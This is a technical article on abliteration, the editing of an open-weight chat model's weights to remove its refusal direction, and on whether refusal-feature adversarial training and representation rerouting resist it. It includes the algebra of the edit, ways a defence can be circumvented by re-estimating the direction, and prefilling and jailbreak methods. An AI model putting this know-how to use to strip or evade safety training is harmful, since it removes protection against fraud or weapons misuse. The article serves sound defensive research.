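# Removing the refusal direction from models trained with refusal-feature adversarial training or representation rerouting

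## Refusal directions, open weights and the two defences in question

A refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's internal activity that strengthens when the model processes a harmful request and helps cause a refusal. Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. In many of these models, the difference between requests the model will answer and requests it will decline lies largely along a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set by training) can estimate that direction and edit the weights so that the model no longer uses it. Practitioners call this abliteration.

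Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. Refusal-feature adversarial training and representation rerouting, both from 2024, are among the best known. Whether either method withstands removal of the refusal direction is a narrower question than whether it makes a model safe.

### The residual stream and the difference in means

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current chat models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. The vector starts as a stored representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running sum. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. At the last token of the prompt, the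 sum has to contain whatever the model needs to begin its reply, including whether to open with "Sure" or with "I'm sorry".

Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions in this space. If harmfulness lies along a direction, one fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries increases with harmfulness, whether the prompt concerns burglary or malware. An observer can then read harmfulness off the activations, but the model itself may not use that information. To show that the model relies on the sum, researchers must intervene to change it and check whether the reply changes.

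The usual way to estimate such a direction is the difference in means. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same place for each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the harmful prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Measured along this vector, the harmful average is at 4.8 and the harmless average at −0.2, so the full gap of 5 lies along one direction, while the separate coordinates show gaps of only 3 and 4. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks of individual prompts, but the result still includes anything that differs systematically between the two sets, whether or not it has to do with harm. The estimate also does not account for how widely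 each group scatters around its average, so a large difference in means does not guarantee that the groups are easy to tell apart.

### The finding that started the subject

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tried the intervention on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate vectors by difference in means and kept the one that performed best on a small validation set.

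They then used directional ablation to erase each activation's component along the vector while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of these requests, but after ablation they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. They also added the vector to the activations while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, which made the models refuse requests they would ordinarily have followed. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

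The two results are persuasive together because damage to the model could explain why removing the refusal direction stops refusals, but not why adding it on harmless prompts produces fluent ones. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, to judge whether the reply was safe. They needed the second score because a reply can contain no stock phrases and still be harmless.

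The same paper made the change permanent through weight orthogonalization, which edits the weights so that no component can write along the chosen direction. This is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction at run time. The paper puts the computing cost at under five dollars for a 70-billion-parameter model. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the edited models mostly scored within the margin of error of the originals, but their accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods.

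The edit worked better on some models and under some test conditions than others. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the edited Qwen 7B answered 79.2% harmfully, against 7.0% before the edit. For Llama 2 70B, the figure after the edit was 4.4% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of the conversation) and 62.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the system prompt probably did not explain the whole gap. A single direction therefore describes refusal in these models well as a first approximation, but not completely.

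The paper was presented as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find the direction, and it acknowledged that its method relied on several heuristics. It left open what the direction means, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal as such. It also left open whether the finding would carry over to larger or proprietary models.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the removal test on four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation still raised harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%. Researchers also disagree about how many refusal directions there are. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own defence, cites one group that found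 several independent directions and another that found different directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of the second group's directions had nearly the same effect.

### Why open weights change the threat

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model online can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, cut off users and quickly replace the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with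 open weights, which leaves only the protection built into the weights themselves.

Developers also cannot repair that protection after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated users can still find a copy elsewhere, and nobody can make users adopt a corrected version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers must set the safety margin differently for open-weight models, because most deployment-stage safeguards disappear with release.

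Someone who holds the weights needs only one successful edit, has no deadline, and can pass the result on to people who could not have made it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. These are counts of repositories, sorted by a language model, and they include models retrained to remove safeguards as well as directional edits, so they do not measure how common abliteration is. They do show that an edited model, once published, seldom depends on the person who made it.

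Studies of defences describe this situation with a threat model, a description of what each side can do. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, a supply of harmful and harmless prompts and unlimited computing time, and who chooses how to carry out the edit. The developer trains the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes another defence, assumes a similar attacker with limited resources. The attacker's resources matter when comparing results, because a defence may stop a quick automated edit but fail against one that takes more time and effort.

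The two questions considered here do not cover retraining on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is therefore to make tampering burdensome. A defence that defeats directional edits would block an attack that takes few resources, but attackers could still retrain the model, which takes more.

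### Two defences and two questions

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They call the refusal direction the "refusal feature". ReFAT fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is ablated, so the model has to learn to recognise harm without its most obvious signal. They were mainly concerned with jailbreak prompts, inputs worded to get past a model's refusals, which they found work largely by suppressing the refusal direction.

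*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting (RR) as its main circuit-breaker method. RR trains the model so that its activations on harmful content move away from their original values. This is meant to make a model that has already begun a harmful answer become incoherent and fail to finish it, whatever attack was used.

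ReFAT trains a model with its refusal direction ablated. The question is whether this makes a later weight edit ineffective even when the editor can examine the finished model. For representation rerouting, the question is whether the model's safe behaviour still depends on a direction that someone can find in its activations and remove.

Both depend on which direction the attacker removes. Training changes the weights and therefore the activations. In the toy case above, the original model separated harmful from harmless prompts along (3, 4). Suppose that after defensive training the two averages differ by (4, −3) instead, at right angles to the old direction. An attacker who removes (3, 4) from the new model takes away nothing that distinguishes the groups, so the model still refuses. An attacker who runs the same prompts through the new model and subtracts the averages gets (4, −3), but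 nobody has yet tested the model against removal of this re-estimated direction.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* uses separate symbols for the defender's reference direction and the attacker's estimate on the released model. Which direction an attack uses can make a large difference in practice. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a defence that allows refusal to be removed but alters the content of the answers, notes that re-estimating the direction brought the success rate of attacks on the decoy defence back up to 0.65. It agrees with earlier critics that tests of durability mislead unless the attack is derived again on the defended model. An experiment with the old direction can show that a defence fails, but not that it works against somebody who has the weights.

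### How experiments measure harm, and what a low score can hide

Most of the evidence is reported as either an attack success rate (ASR) or a harm score. The ASR is the share of harmful requests whose replies under attack a judge model classifies as harmful. Yu and colleagues, for example, averaged the verdicts of three judges. A harm score grades each reply between 0 and 1. StrongREJECT, the scorer that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, checks whether the model refused and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Two sets of replies can have the same average harm score but different ASRs. For example, ten half-useful answers might average 0.5, and so might five complete answers and five refusals. The second set has an ASR of 50%, but the ASR of the first could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how useful an answer must be for the judge to count it as harmful.

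Many of the experiments also use prefilling, an attack in which whoever runs the model writes the opening words of its reply, as if it had agreed, and the model continues from there. Ordinary refusal training defends poorly against this because it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a standard Llama 3 8B model complied with 12.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, and with 84.9% after prefilling. Prefilling requires no change to the weights, so resistance to abliteration adds little protection against someone who has downloaded the model if prefilling still works.

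A defence can also score well by refusing everything, so experimenters measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They usually do this with benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and XSTest is a common collection. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, before any defensive training, had a compliance rate of 97.2% on 100 XSTest prompts, which provides a rough baseline for judging defended models.

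Measuring over-refusal misses some failures, because a model can stop being useful without refusing. Brugere and colleagues therefore measure coherence, the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness, the share that answer the question asked. One defended model in their tests, asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog, said it did not understand the word "controversial". Another, asked about making a replica document for a prank, wrote a heading and then repeated it. A harm classifier rates both replies as safe, and would do so even if the requests had been dangerous.

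Their results include several very low harm scores of this sort, all on defended models under attack:

| Defence and base model | Harm score | What else the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.003 | 86% of harmless test prompts refused |
| AMRA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.007 | 17% of replies answered the question |
| Representation rerouting, Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 62% of replies were coherent |

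Latent adversarial training uses a search procedure to find disturbances to a model's activations and trains the model to behave safely under them. AMRA scrambles the activations that carry refusal. All three models look nearly perfect when judged only by the harm score.

Zou and colleagues designed rerouting to send harmful processing towards "incoherent or refusal representations", so garbled replies to dangerous requests are partly intended. The rerouting result therefore needs more careful reading than the others, because a single coherence figure does not separate these replies from garbled replies to ordinary requests, which are a fault.

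A clumsy attack can also break the model, so that it stops refusing but produces incoherent text. Its low harm score would then not be evidence that the defence works. Brugere and colleagues therefore score each defence against the strongest version of the attack that still leaves the model coherent.

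## What the algebra of removing a direction settles

Weight orthogonalization has the same effect on the residual stream as directional ablation, provided the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. The proof's conditions matter because the perturbation that ReFAT uses in training does not meet them.

### One operation, two formulas

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token, and let r be a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction. The dot product r·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the extent of h along r. Directional ablation subtracts that part:

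h' = h − r(r·h)

Because r has length 1, r·h' = r·h − r·h = 0, so h' has no component along r. The part of h at right angles to r is unchanged.

Weight orthogonalization makes the same subtraction inside a matrix. Each attention component and each multi-layer perceptron ends in a matrix W, which turns an internal vector t into the contribution Wt that the model adds to the stream. That contribution is a weighted sum of the columns of W. The edit removes the part along r from every column:

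W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW is the row of dot products between r and the columns. No weighted sum of the new columns can extend along r.

For r = (0.6, 0.8) and W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]], the input (1, 0) produces the output (2, 1), the first column of W. The output's component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Editing the matrix instead uses rᵀW = (2, 0.8) and gives W' = [[0.8, −0.48], [−0.6, 0.36]]. With W', the input (1, 0) also produces (0.8, −0.6).

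A real model has many such matrices, and each one reads what the earlier ones wrote. Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence by following the running sum. Write P for the operation of removing the part along r, and note that P(a + b) = Pa + Pb. With the bias b (a constant that some components add) written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The stream starts as the token's embedding e. Ablation turns it into Pe, and an edited embedding table already contains Pe, so the two models start out equal.
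2. Suppose the two models have the same stream x at some later point, at this token and all earlier ones, with nothing along r. The next component reads the same values in both and computes the same t.
3. The ablated model adds Wt + b and then removes the part along r, which gives P(x + Wt + b) = x + W't + Pb. The edited model adds W't + Pb to x directly. The results are equal.
4. The new stream also has nothing along r, so steps 2 and 3 repeat up to the last layer.

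*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a paper on reducing mistaken refusals, relies on this equivalence to avoid extra computation at run time.

Step 3 requires Px = x, which holds only if every earlier contribution has lost its part along r. The edit must therefore cover the token embeddings, any position embeddings, the output matrices of attention and the perceptrons, and the biases. If the embeddings are left unedited, their part along r stays in the sum through the last layer, because the edited layers have no output along r to cancel it. Missing a bias does less damage, since a bias adds the same amount for every prompt and cannot by itself distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

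Arditi and colleagues leave normalization, which rescales activations, out of their description. In most models, it acts on the copy of the stream that a component reads. Equal streams give equal copies, so the proof still holds. The proof would fail in a model that rescales a component's output entry by entry before adding it to the stream. For example, doubling the second entry of (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.8, −1.2), which again has a part along r.

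Under these conditions, results from ablating one direction at run time, at every layer and token, also apply to the model with edited weights. An experimenter who tests a defended model this way does not need to test the permanent edit separately.

### Why the two averages coincide

Suppose that at some layer the activations average (1, 1) on harmless prompts and (4, 5) on harmful ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8) as before. The harmless average has a component of 1.4 along r, and removing it leaves (0.16, −0.12). The harmful average has a component of 6.4 along r, and removing it leaves the same vector. Ablation makes the two averages equal whatever their original values, because they differ only by a multiple of r and ablation removes every multiple of r.

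Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, studied linear concept erasure, which means changing a set of vectors so that no linear predictor can detect some concept in them. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average vector. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy used to train classifiers, replacing a set of predictions with their average never increases the expected loss.

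That property gives one half of the proof. Replacing a linear predictor's prediction for each prompt with its average prediction for that prompt's class cannot raise the loss. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class average. If the class averages coincide, the averaged predictions are therefore the same for every prompt, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

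A second theorem in the paper shows that, with two classes, a linear edit achieves this exactly when it sends the difference in means to zero. Directional ablation does so if and only if r lies along that difference. Suppose that defensive training turns the difference from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but removing the old direction from (4, 3) leaves (1.12, −0.84), a vector of length 1.4, or 28% of the length before removal. A direction taken from the undefended model can therefore look almost right and still leave a signal that the defended model can use.

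Ablation also changes more than it has to. Belrose and colleagues show that the smallest edit with the same guarantee is usually a slanted projection that takes account of correlations between features. When they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with their method and to 3.24 with an older, less precise one. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. With the older method alone, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. Similarly, part of what happens after ablating a refusal direction may come from damage to neighbouring features.

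However, in preliminary experiments for *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that LEACE, which makes the smallest edit, did not improve their control over refusals and often made it worse.

### What equal averages leave in place

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the limits of the theorem in a study of image embeddings, the vectors that hospitals might share instead of the images.

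The theorem's first limit is that it does not rule out nonlinear predictors. Suppose that after ablation every harmless prompt lies at 0 along some other axis, while half the harmful prompts lie at −3 and half at +3. Both groups average 0, so the theorem applies. But a component that squares the value separates the two groups perfectly, and a multi-layer perceptron can approximate a square.

Even a weighted sum can remain informative if its performance is not measured by a convex loss. For example, if three of every four harmful prompts score −1, the fourth scores +3, and all harmless prompts score 0, both groups average 0. Classifying scores below −0.5 as harmful still catches three-quarters of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. He and colleagues make the corresponding point about AUROC, which measures how well a predictor ranks one group above the other.

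The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit, taken as a whole, so it may not hold within subsets of that data. He and colleagues erased one attribute of photographs in tests with four image models, and could still detect it among photographs that shared a second attribute. For refusal, harmful and harmless prompts might differ in one direction when they are about fraud and in the opposite direction when they are about malware, so that the differences cancel in the overall average. A model that also represents the topic could still use both differences. The same mathematics applies to text, but the image results don't provide an estimate of how often this happens in chat models.

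### What a surviving refusal must use

Suppose someone removes a correctly estimated direction, and the model still refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because a model could refuse everything without using any information about the prompt. A model that still tells the two apart must be getting that information in one of a few ways.

A model that still refuses after the removal may be using another layer or token position. The estimate of the refusal direction comes from one place in the model, and harmful and harmless prompts may differ along another direction elsewhere. Decoy Direction Optimization tries to exploit this. *Fool's Gold* describes the method as adding a signal at right angles to refusal on harmful prompts, so that an attacker's estimate points at the decoy. Suppose that, where the attacker measures, the decoy contributes 10 to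 the difference in means and the refusal signal contributes 1. Removing the combined direction (10, 1) makes the averages coincide there. At a layer with only the refusal signal, (0, 1), removing the same direction leaves about 99% of that signal.

Later layers may also recompute harmfulness. Ablation removes one of several thousand dimensions, and the activations at earlier tokens still represent the words of the request. A later component can use those activations to compute that the request is harmful and write the result along a different direction. Belrose and colleagues met this problem when they erased a concept from a whole network, so they fitted each layer's edit only after applying the previous ones. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so directions fitted to the unedited model may not erase the concept.

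This applies even to the layer where the attacker measured the direction. Ablating r at that layer alone makes the averages there equal. When the edit covers the whole model, earlier layers receive altered inputs and may produce different outputs, including a new difference between the averages at right angles to r. The activations still have no component along r, but their averages may differ.

An early experiment on Llama 2 gives some reason to expect more than one route to refusal. In an online discussion, Arditi reported that he and his collaborators had found a set of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention component) that could induce refusal. When they disabled those heads, the model still refused strongly, which he took as a sign of other pathways. The experiment shows that part of a network can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. However, disabling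 heads is a different intervention from removing a direction, and directional ablation later proved much more effective on that model family.

The remaining possibility is a nonlinear readout, as in the example with −3 and +3. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained under an erasure constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. ReFAT is close to that setup, but it does not force a nonlinear encoding, because the model can also carry the signal elsewhere or recompute it.

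These routes differ in what an attacker can find afterwards. A signal at another layer, or one that the model recomputes, may appear as a new difference in means if the attacker measures in the right place. A purely nonlinear signal would not appear there, but it cannot stay nonlinear all the way through the model, because the model scores each candidate first word by a weighted sum of the final, normalized activations. If "I'm" outscores "Sure" on every harmful prompt and loses to it on every harmless one, the averages of those activations must differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that difference might only block particular opening words, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded directions close to the output.

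### Where ReFAT's perturbation departs from a weight edit

ReFAT sounds like practice against weight orthogonalization, but the operation that Yu and colleagues define differs from the edit in several ways.

| | ReFAT's training perturbation | Weight orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | a separate one for each layer | one for the whole model |
| Value along it | moved towards the harmless average | set to zero |
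| Layers | roughly the last three-quarters | all, including the embeddings |
| Prompts | harmful ones, half the time | every prompt |
| Source of the estimate | the model as it was during training | the finished model, if the attacker re-estimates |

The proof that run-time ablation and weight editing are equivalent fails when each layer uses a different direction. Suppose the residual stream is (0.8, −0.6) after ablation along (0.6, 0.8), and the next layer's direction is (1, 0). Run-time ablation removes the whole component along (1, 0), leaving (0, −0.6). Editing the next layer's matrices against (1, 0) only stops that layer from adding to this component, so the 0.8 from earlier layers stays. A test with separate directions is therefore not a test of the standard weight edit, which uses a single direction.

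Yu and colleagues use two versions of the operation in the table's second row. When they attack a finished model, refusal-feature ablation removes the part along r and then adds back its average value for harmless prompts. In the example above, the harmful average (4, 5) becomes (0.16, −0.12) and then, with 1.4 restored along r, (1, 1), the harmless average.

Marshall and colleagues argue generally for restoring a reference value because zero is an arbitrary point in activation space. Typical activations may be far from it, so a zero component along r need not mean that refusal is absent. In their tests on a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation produced nonsense, but the text was fluent when they also restored the harmless average. Yu and colleagues found that harmless prompts are not centred near zero in Llama 3 8B, and that zeroing the component degraded performance in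 their early, small-scale experiments.

When Arditi and colleagues zeroed one direction in the same model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.8 to 65.0. The discrepancy may arise because they zeroed one direction rather than many, but neither paper tests that explanation.

Yu and colleagues leave out the restoring term during training to save computation. Their published loss also subtracts the whole difference vector from the activation instead of projecting out its direction. Subtraction still moves the average harmful prompt from (4, 5) to (1, 1), but it moves a harmful prompt with an unusually strong signal from (7, 9) only to (4, 5), the average harmful prompt's starting point. Projection would take both to (0.16, −0.12). If training follows the loss as published, the perturbation therefore leaves the model some of the signal that a weight edit removes, at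 least on the most blatant requests.

Training perturbs only harmful prompts. If it zeroed their component along r, that component would be 0 for harmful prompts and about 1.4 for harmless ones, and the model could learn to treat a zero as a sign of harm. The shift avoids this on average by moving the component for harmful prompts to the harmless value. A weight edit gives no such cue because it applies to all prompts equally.

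The restriction also means that the model is never trained to answer harmless requests in the altered state. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the full difference vector on every prompt stopped refusals about as well as ablation did. But it raised the loss on Gemma 2B's own replies to harmless instructions from 0.254 to 0.853, while ablation raised it to 0.311. ReFAT's training does not directly ensure that a defended model will stay useful after an edit that affects every input.

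The unperturbed early layers may matter most. A ReFAT model can represent harmfulness along the usual direction in those layers and copy it to another direction before the perturbation begins. It would then refuse reliably in training, but an edit that covers all layers could remove the signal before it is copied. There is a similar gap in token positions, because Yu and colleagues define the activations in their loss at the last token of the user's message, while a weight edit affects every token, including those of the model's reply. It is uncertain how much the unperturbed layers matter in practice. Arditi reported that ablation mattered only in a narrow range of layers in the original models, and if the same holds after ReFAT, the perturbation may already cover most of the important layers.

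ReFAT recomputes its directions every few training steps, so the model does not train against one fixed set. But even the last set comes from the training prompts and a model that is still being trained, while an attacker computes directions from the finished model using other prompts.

The algebra alone does not guarantee that a model passing ReFAT's own test will also resist weight orthogonalization. The edit is weaker than the training perturbation because it uses a single direction, but stronger because it covers all layers, tokens and prompts, so neither attack contains the other. Ablating one re-estimated direction throughout the finished model at run time would show whether the corresponding weight edit works. If it did not, another direction, or several together, might still do better.

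## Refusal-feature adversarial training and its authors' experiments

Yu and colleagues presented ReFAT at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They designed it to stop jailbreak prompts, which do not change the model's weights. They trained with the refusal direction ablated because, they argued, jailbreaks with very different wording all work by suppressing this one direction in the model's activations.

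### What jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues used four attacks to collect successful jailbreaks of three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. GCG appends a string of tokens that it finds using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request until it works. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of handwritten templates. For each attack, they averaged the activations over the successful prompts and subtracted the average over the same requests in their original wording. They then compared the difference with the refusal direction.

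All four shifts pointed against the refusal direction at every layer except the earliest. The cosine similarity between the shift and the reversed direction was well above a chance baseline, reaching about 0.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma in the published plots. A cosine of 0.5 is very high in a space of several thousand dimensions, but it means that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. Some of the remainder must reflect the extra text that a jailbreak adds, though the measurement cannot rule out that part of the remainder also helps the attack succeed.

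Coalson and Hong (2026) later found the same pattern in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. All six prompt attacks they tested substantially reduced the refusal direction's activation, by up to 83%.

Suppression could still be a side effect of a successful jailbreak rather than its cause, so Yu and colleagues tried undoing it. They reran the successful jailbreak prompts and, at each layer, reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if a jailbreak had pushed the component down to 2, near the harmless average of 1.4, the reset would restore it to the harmful average of 6.4 and leave the prompt's other effects in place. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models. Yu and colleagues show the results in a bar chart without printed values and describe the attacks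 as effectively disabled.

The experiment has a gap because, as Arditi and colleagues had already shown, raising this component makes models refuse even harmless requests. Resetting it to a high value might therefore produce refusals even when the jailbreak had worked some other way. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, count against this explanation. Under the reset, they went from 7.24 to 7.07 for Llama 3, from 7.02 to 6.97 for Mistral and from 6.60 to 6.74 for Gemma. A model that refused everything would have scored far lower. However, these scores are hard to reconcile with the finding by Arditi and colleagues, and counting refusals of harmless requests under the same reset would have settled the question more directly.

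### How close ablation comes to the worst case

In adversarial training, the developer normally searches for the disturbance that does the most damage to the model's behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The search takes most of the computing time. Yu and colleagues claim that removing the refusal direction is already close to the most damaging disturbance. If so, the developer could skip the search.

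For each HarmBench request that a model refused, they injected a vector of length 1 into the residual stream across all layers and measured how this changed the balance between a refusal and a compliant answer. They tested the refusal direction and 99 random vectors, then ranked the 100 results. From this ranking, they conclude that refusal directions taken from the last few layers come close to the worst-case perturbation.

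Ranking above 99 random vectors shows that the refusal direction matters, but not that it is close to the most damaging direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical component is 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest among 99 random vectors is only about 0.04. If the damage from a small push is proportional to its component along the most damaging direction, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that direction would do clearly more damage than any of the 99 random vectors, but only a tenth of the possible damage.

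The published formulas add some doubt because they don't match the text, which describes a log-likelihood ratio and the removal of the refusal direction. The formulas instead divide one log-probability by another and add the direction. Taken literally, they would give a high rank to a vector that strengthens refusal. The mismatch is probably a notation error, because removing the direction clearly weakens refusal in the same three models.

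Some attacks work better than the difference in means. Coalson and Hong start from that estimate and improve it by gradient search. They note that in earlier work, directions found this way outperformed those computed from average activations.

The attack results support the method better than the ranking does. On each of the three undefended models, RFA had a higher success rate than any of the four prompt attacks. On Gemma, for example, it reached 92.8%, compared with 61.4% for GCG, the next best. A developer who wanted to train against a damaging disturbance that takes little compute had good reason to choose RFA, even if a search could find a more damaging one.

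### The training procedure

Each training step uses a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals and a batch of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the sum of a safety term and a utility term:

safety term = −p × log P(refusal with the direction removed) − (1 − p) × log P(refusal with the model intact)

utility term = −log P(helpful answer with the model intact)

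Here P is the probability the model gives the target reply, and p is the probability of ablation, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 when intact and 0.1 when the refusal direction is ablated. The safety term is 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 1.2, and nearly all of it comes from the ablated case. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to refuse without the refusal direction. The easiest way to do that is to refuse everything, which the utility term penalises.

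The algorithm makes one random draw per step, so it ablates the refusal feature on either all the harmful requests in a batch or none. Yu and colleagues also tried ablation probabilities (p) of 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety under attack and safety on plainly worded requests.

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless conversations from the set that Zou and colleagues had assembled for circuit breakers. They added 150 XSTest prompts, with answers written by Llama 3 8B. Training made one pass over the data. Further passes raised the average attack success rate, which Yu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

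ReFAT recomputes the difference in means at each layer every 4 steps, because the activations change during training. Each computation uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts. An average over 32 prompts is fairly noisy, so successive directions differ partly by chance. This may help the defence, since the model is trained against a range of nearby directions instead of one vector.

#### Layers, tokens and the form of the removal

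The appendix lists the ablated layers as 8 to 32 for Llama 3 and Mistral and 7 to 28 for Gemma, roughly the last three-quarters of each model. Yu and colleagues compared this with ablating all layers, the last half and the last quarter, and found that training was usually most stable when they ablated the last three-quarters or the last half.

The appendix does not list the ablated tokens, but the loss refers to activations at the last token of the user's message, which Yu and colleagues treat as the point that determines whether the model refuses or complies.

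The loss and the pseudocode both write the removal as a subtraction, so its effect can accumulate if code repeats it at layer after layer. In the running example, subtracting the difference takes a harmful prompt's component along the direction from 6.4 to 1.4. The residual stream carries that value forward, so if the next layer adds nothing along the direction, a second subtraction takes it to −3.6. Projection does not accumulate, because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. An implementation that subtracts from activations saved during an undisturbed run would also avoid the build-up, and the formula is compatible with either version. With the build-up, the model would train on harmful prompts whose activations are pushed far past the harmless average, a state that a weight edit does not produce.

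#### Low-rank adapters

Yu and colleagues used low-rank adapters, a common way to save memory in fine-tuning, instead of retraining the full weight matrices. The developer freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + BA in place of W.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At a rank of 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, so together they have about 1 million entries, or 6% as many. Yu and colleagues used this rank for Llama 3 and Mistral and a rank of 64 for Gemma, with adapters on all the linear sub-layers. Each adapter can therefore change its matrix's output in at most 128 dimensions, which is still more than enough for the model to represent harmfulness along a new direction.

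After training, the developer can add BA to W and release only the sum, which is an ordinary matrix that anyone can orthogonalize. If the developer releases the adapter as a separate file, users can leave it out and run the undefended model. They can also do this whenever the original weights are already public, as they are for all three models in these experiments. ReFAT could protect against a weight edit only if the developer applied it before the first release.

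### Results under refusal-feature ablation

Yu and colleagues tested the finished models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar collection. They compared ReFAT with four other kinds of training. Refusal training uses the same data without the ablation. R2D2 trains on a pool of GCG jailbreaks that it keeps updating, and CAT uses gradient search to disturb the token embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses gradient search to disturb the residual stream itself. The table gives the attack success rate under RFA, in percent:

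| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 44.6 | not completed |
| CAT | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| LAT | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

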